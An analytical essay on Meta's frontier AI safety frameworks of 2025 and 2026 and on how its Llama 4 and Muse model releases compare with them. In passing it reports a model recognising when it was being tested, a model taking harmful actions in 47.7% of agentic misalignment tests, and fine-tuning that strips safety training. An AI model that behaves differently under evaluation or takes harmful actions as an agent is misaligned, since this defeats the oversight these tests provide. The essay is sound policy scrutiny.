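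The text probably supports the looser reading better, though the strict one is the safer policy. Under the looser reading, the model in the WhatsApp example could launch even if its safeguards did not reduce the risk to moderate, although the leadership team could still demand improvements. Under either reading, Meta may not publish the weights of a high-risk model. The 2026 version defines internal deployment, closed release and open release separately.

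### How a critical model can become a high-risk one

If a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and tries to reduce the risk to moderate. It also investigates whether other barriers to the catastrophic outcome remain, since each scenario covers only part of the path to that outcome. If Meta finds another barrier, it adds a new threat scenario to the framework and tests the model again. The model "can move to the High threshold in the new iteration", and development can resume. If Meta finds no other barrier, it keeps looking for safeguards and resumes development only once it has adequate ones.

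For example, suppose a model enables novices to carry out a complex laboratory procedure reliably, but Meta's experts find that the novices would still need a restricted material. Meta adds a scenario to test whether the model can help them obtain it. The model fails the test, so Meta lowers the model's risk level from critical to high.

There is a good case for this provision. A scenario that Meta wrote before the model existed may cover less of the path to a catastrophic outcome than Meta thought, and halting development over a step that can't lead there by itself would be wasteful. The provision also requires Meta to look for the remaining barriers and test the model against them. Because the model moves only to high risk, Meta still can't publish its weights.

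The case against it is that Meta can change the test after its model has failed. Meta runs the investigation, involves external experts only "where relevant", and decides whether a barrier is strong enough to count. It also has an interest in finding a sufficient barrier, because otherwise it would have to abandon an expensive model. The Seoul commitments require companies to publish such changes and their reasons, but not to get approval for them. Stelling and colleagues warn that without change logs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a weaker commitment.

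The provision also does not quite work as written. A model is critical if it uniquely enables "at least one" scenario that could be sufficient for the outcome, so adding a scenario that the model does not enable would leave it critical because it still enables the old one. To move the model to high, Meta would have to remove the old scenario, decide that it was not sufficient, or require a model to enable both. The framework does not specify which, and the choice would affect how Meta rates every later model.

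The provision seems a reasonable way to correct mistakes, but it needs an outside check, which Meta does not provide. The immediate danger comes from further development rather than published weights. Still, a barrier that justified the lower rating could disappear later, for instance if another company's model helped people obtain the restricted material. Meta would need to recheck the barrier before any open release.

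### Stopping conditions at other companies

METR compared twelve policies in March 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in eight and for halting development in seven. Meta's framework had both. OpenAI's rules were the most similar to Meta's. OpenAI would deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing only those at "high" or lower. But it said restricting a model to trusted parties could count as a safeguard, whereas Meta treats access for trusted partners as a form of external release.

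Other companies' commitments varied in strength. Microsoft said it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promised only that it would not deploy a model with such a risk. Google DeepMind wrote that its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold, so it did not commit to either.

When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies in late 2025, they gave Meta 50% for its commitment to halt development, level with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and ahead of the other eight. They called the commitment clear but objected that the "uniquely enable" criterion measures risk relative to what already exists rather than absolute harm.

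If Anthropic could not adequately protect a model already in use, even with interim measures, its policy was to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Meta could not withdraw a model this way after openly releasing its weights, so its stopping conditions for open weights have to work before the release.

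## How Meta's releases since 2025 compare with the framework

### Llama 4

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, as open weights on 5 April 2025, two months after it published the framework. In the model card, the document that accompanies a release, Meta described testing whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyber outcome. It gave no results for the chemical and biological weapons tests and did not state a risk level for either model.

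Llama 4's risk level has to be inferred. If it counted as frontier AI, Meta must have rated it moderate, because the framework allowed release at no other level. Alternatively, Meta may have thought the models too weak to be in scope. The launch scores are a poor guide to whether they were. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted boosting the scores with specialised versions it never released, and the public version did not perform as well.

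Leaving out the rating did not breach the framework, because Meta did not add reporting requirements until 2026. But it left outsiders with very little to check. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism. That finding concerns what Meta disclosed, and Meta may have run such tests without reporting them. The scores from Stelling and colleagues cover the written policy, so they don't show whether Meta followed it.

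### The revision of April 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Meta replaced its framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched a new model called Muse Spark. The main changes in the Advanced AI Scaling Framework pull in both directions:

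| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Significant uplift for high risk, "uniquely enable" for critical | "Substantially contribute" | Tighter |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Mostly wording |
| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| Access to a high-risk model | Core research team only | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
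| Risk areas | Cyber, chemical and biological | Loss of control added | Tighter |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Tighter |
| Reporting | No report required | Preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |
| Tests for open weights | Enhancements in general | Testers retrain the model | Tighter |

A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. In the change log, Meta says this test replaces "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. That slightly overstates the change, because the 2025 test for high risk was already significant uplift. The new test is still stricter, because a model can be a material factor even when a rival's model would have served the attacker equally well. Part of the definition of critical risk still uses "uniquely enable", but Meta dropped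 the condition that the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 text already let Meta release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The change at the critical level matters more. Under the 2025 text, Meta had to halt development while it looked for safeguards. The new version drops that instruction, and its table lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it does not define. Elsewhere in the document, Meta promises to continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, so the two versions may lead to the same result.

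Meta also allowed itself to try a model on a small percentage of its users after a preliminary assessment and before the full release. It did this with early versions of Muse Spark, with chemical and biological safeguards turned on.

The revision includes numbers, which the 2025 text lacked. For example, a model stays at moderate cyber risk if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. For a model above moderate risk in biology, Meta's illustrative standard uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. The second figure is low, because a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that testers had disguised or manipulated.

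Naming the decision-makers shows who is responsible but doesn't make them independent. Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, approves deployments and also leads the laboratory that builds the models. The Director of Alignment and Risk works under Wang.

The most important addition for open weights is the rule about retraining. Before publishing weights, Meta has to consider attackers who train the model further, and has to train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do. Refusals that disappear after a little fine-tuning should therefore be treated as almost no protection in an open release.

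### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Muse Spark was the first test of the new text. Meta launched it in its Meta AI assistant on 8 April 2026 and did not release the weights. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published the same day, said the company's standards would apply to frontier models "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed". An API lets outside developers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers.

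Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains the evidence. It is dated 28 April, about three weeks after the model's release, but the launch post already refers to such a report. Meta either published the full report after the model or revised an earlier version.

Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta could not rule out that the model in this state would substantially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. The model did much better than human experts on biological knowledge and on finding faults in laboratory work. Meta also reported direct evidence of abilities that could help people acquire, produce or release harmful agents. It rated cyber and loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower.

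Meta then added safeguards that refuse dangerous requests, try to detect and deter people who persist, and look for worrying patterns in users' activity over time. With these in place, Meta AI refused 98.0% of BioTIER requests and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents, compared with 75.4% and 88.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Meta tested through an API. Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower and approved the launch.

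This is much more than Meta disclosed about Llama 4. The process included a rating before safeguards, named decision-makers, and a second rating afterwards, which matches the new framework fairly well, though with some gaps. Meta postponed a full assessment of its third biological outcome, new weapons developed by highly skilled people, until a later deployment makes it necessary. Meta also reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Meta's follow-up found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision.

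Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases on a test of misaligned behaviour in AI agents, just under the 50% that Meta gives in the framework as an illustrative maximum. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit the day before the launch, so it could have chosen the figure after seeing the score. No public evidence shows that it did, but a limit published months earlier would be more convincing.

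Meta published similar reports on the next models in the series. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026), the company judged the existing safeguards adequate for a follow-up model. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) again covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, along with tests of whether the model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

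### Why Meta withheld the weights

One possible safety reason for not releasing Muse Spark's weights is that the safeguards that brought it down to moderate risk mostly run on Meta's servers and would not come with a download. Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". The framework requires testing for malicious fine-tuning before an open release, so the April assessment could not have justified one.

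That doesn't show that safety was the motive. In October 2026, Wang said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Zuckerberg had also signalled more caution about open source in a July 2025 policy paper on superintelligence, which The Decoder read as a sign that Meta would not release its most advanced AI. Both statements describe a policy for Meta's best models as a class, regardless of how a particular model does in Meta's tests.

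The commercial explanation fits the same facts. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as a pivot from the open-weights strategy to "a closed alternative". Fortune called the model primarily an in-house tool, at least for now. A company that publishes its best weights also gives them to its competitors, and Meta later began selling access to its models through an API and a subscription coding product.

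The framework and commercial interests probably both played a part. The framework alone would have blocked an open release on the evidence Meta had in April, but Meta also had a commercial reason not to release openly.

### Would the 2025 text have allowed an open release?

The older framework may have been more permissive for Muse Spark than its successor, despite its flat "do not release" rule.

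Under the 2025 text, Muse Spark was unlikely to be critical, because closed models from other companies had similar biological abilities, so it could hardly "uniquely" enable anything. Whether it was high-risk depended on its uplift over existing resources, including AI models. Meta's "bottleneck" tests, which cover the steps that would otherwise stop a real attacker, suggest how that comparison might have gone. They compare Muse Spark with open-weight models that Meta does not name. Muse Spark scored higher than the strongest of these on chemical threats (66.7% against 53.3%), lower on biological threats (50.0% against 56.3%), and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0%).

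Scores like these don't measure uplift, which requires a trial with people. But the 2025 text let the control group use existing models, such as that open model, and Muse Spark might well have added little beyond them. Meta could then have rated it moderate and published the weights. The 2026 text makes that harder, because its criterion is whether the model is a material factor and it requires Meta to test a retrained version.

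Keeping the model inside Meta AI would have been acceptable under the 2025 text too, provided the safeguards did reduce the risk to moderate.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026. That month, Zuckerberg wrote in the Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*, "Rather than centralizing superintelligence, we should distribute it widely". This isn't quite a promise to publish weights, because Meta could also distribute superintelligence by giving everyone a personal agent that runs on Meta's servers, and the essay does promise everyone such an agent.

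Muse Glimmer, released the same month, is a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that Meta used the larger model to help train it. Anyone may use it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta places the model outside the definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

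The chemical and biological rating rests on tests of the model itself. Some of them also appear in the Muse Spark report, and the card includes Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, for context:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical molecular biology | 41.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Practical virology | 37.0% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
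| Correcting laboratory protocols | 80.2% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 75.2% | 85.6% | 84.2% |

Meta reasoned that Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, so it was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Meta also ran its bottleneck tests, which gave the same rating.

Meta inferred Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control ratings from those of Muse Spark, which was rated moderate or lower in both areas. Glimmer is weaker, so Meta gave it the same rating. For cyberattacks, the inference is reasonable but not certain. Meta had rated Muse Spark for use inside Meta AI, where it could watch for misuse and nobody could retrain the model, whereas Glimmer's users can retrain it and run it without Meta's monitoring. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in one of Meta's harder cyber tests, which leaves some margin for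 error, but the card describes no test of a retrained Glimmer. The framework didn't require one because Glimmer was out of scope.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, is harder to assess. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates that it is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, so it belongs to the series whose first model Meta rated in April as high-risk before safeguards.

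Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations. It also says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

People could download the weights before they could read the full report. The April framework calls for a report "in a timely manner" and a prompt update when a closed model becomes an open one, so a short delay may comply with the text. But Meta can't withdraw the model after the weights are released, even if readers of the report find a serious mistake.

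Users can also undo additional safety training. Meta released the model with support for further training in PyTorch's TorchTitan software, through both worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Developers have many legitimate uses for this support, but an attacker could use it to undo the safety training.

The release could be consistent with the April text in at least three ways. Meta may have done deeper tests and ruled out the danger it couldn't before, since the earlier high rating was partly a precaution. The new safety training may have survived retraining, which would be a notable technical result because researchers have easily undone such protections before. Or Meta may have decided that the model added little to what people could already download. Kimi K3 roughly matches the original Muse Spark on the tests in the table above, and Meta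 had used a similar comparison for Glimmer.

The third explanation seems the most likely, though this is a guess, and it fits the April text least well. Under the revised "net new" criterion, a dangerous model should not become acceptable just because Kimi K3 exists, although Meta could still find some support for the comparison in its unchanged definition of an uplift study. Settling the matter would require the results for a version of Muse Spark Open that testers had trained to stop refusing and to do well in biology and cyberattacks.

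Meta may also have had reasons to release the model that were unrelated to risk. Kitson reports that Wang wants open-source AI development to remain centred in the United States. Kitson also links the release to exemptions for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act. The European explanation is weaker because the exemptions do not cover models that pose systemic risk, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, puts the cut-off exactly where frontier models start. Meta also attached limited commercial terms to the licence, which it had not done for Glimmer.

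### Muse Wonder and the renamed framework

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model and kept it closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces two versions of that model as the company's most capable, available through its API and coding product. Wang's remark about security and performance is the public explanation for keeping them closed. That explanation would apply to Meta's best model at any time, whatever its risk rating.

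The order of releases fits this. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say then whether it planned to open the weights. By the time it opened version 1.2, it had two newer generations to sell. If Meta continues this way, its open models will trail its closed ones. The delay helps safety somewhat, because Meta can watch how people misuse a model on its own servers before anyone downloads it. But it does not make the model less dangerous, and the framework contains no rule that an older model is safe to open.

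Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark Open under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Glimmer's card still used the name Advanced AI Scaling Framework in August, so Meta probably changed the name between the two releases. In the announcement, Meta gives no version number and doesn't say whether it changed anything else. Its claim of compliance refers to the thresholds in that document, so if they differ from those of April, Muse Spark Open may have passed a different test from the one Meta applied to Muse Spark. Meta promised in April to record and justify every update in a change log, which should show whether the thresholds changed.
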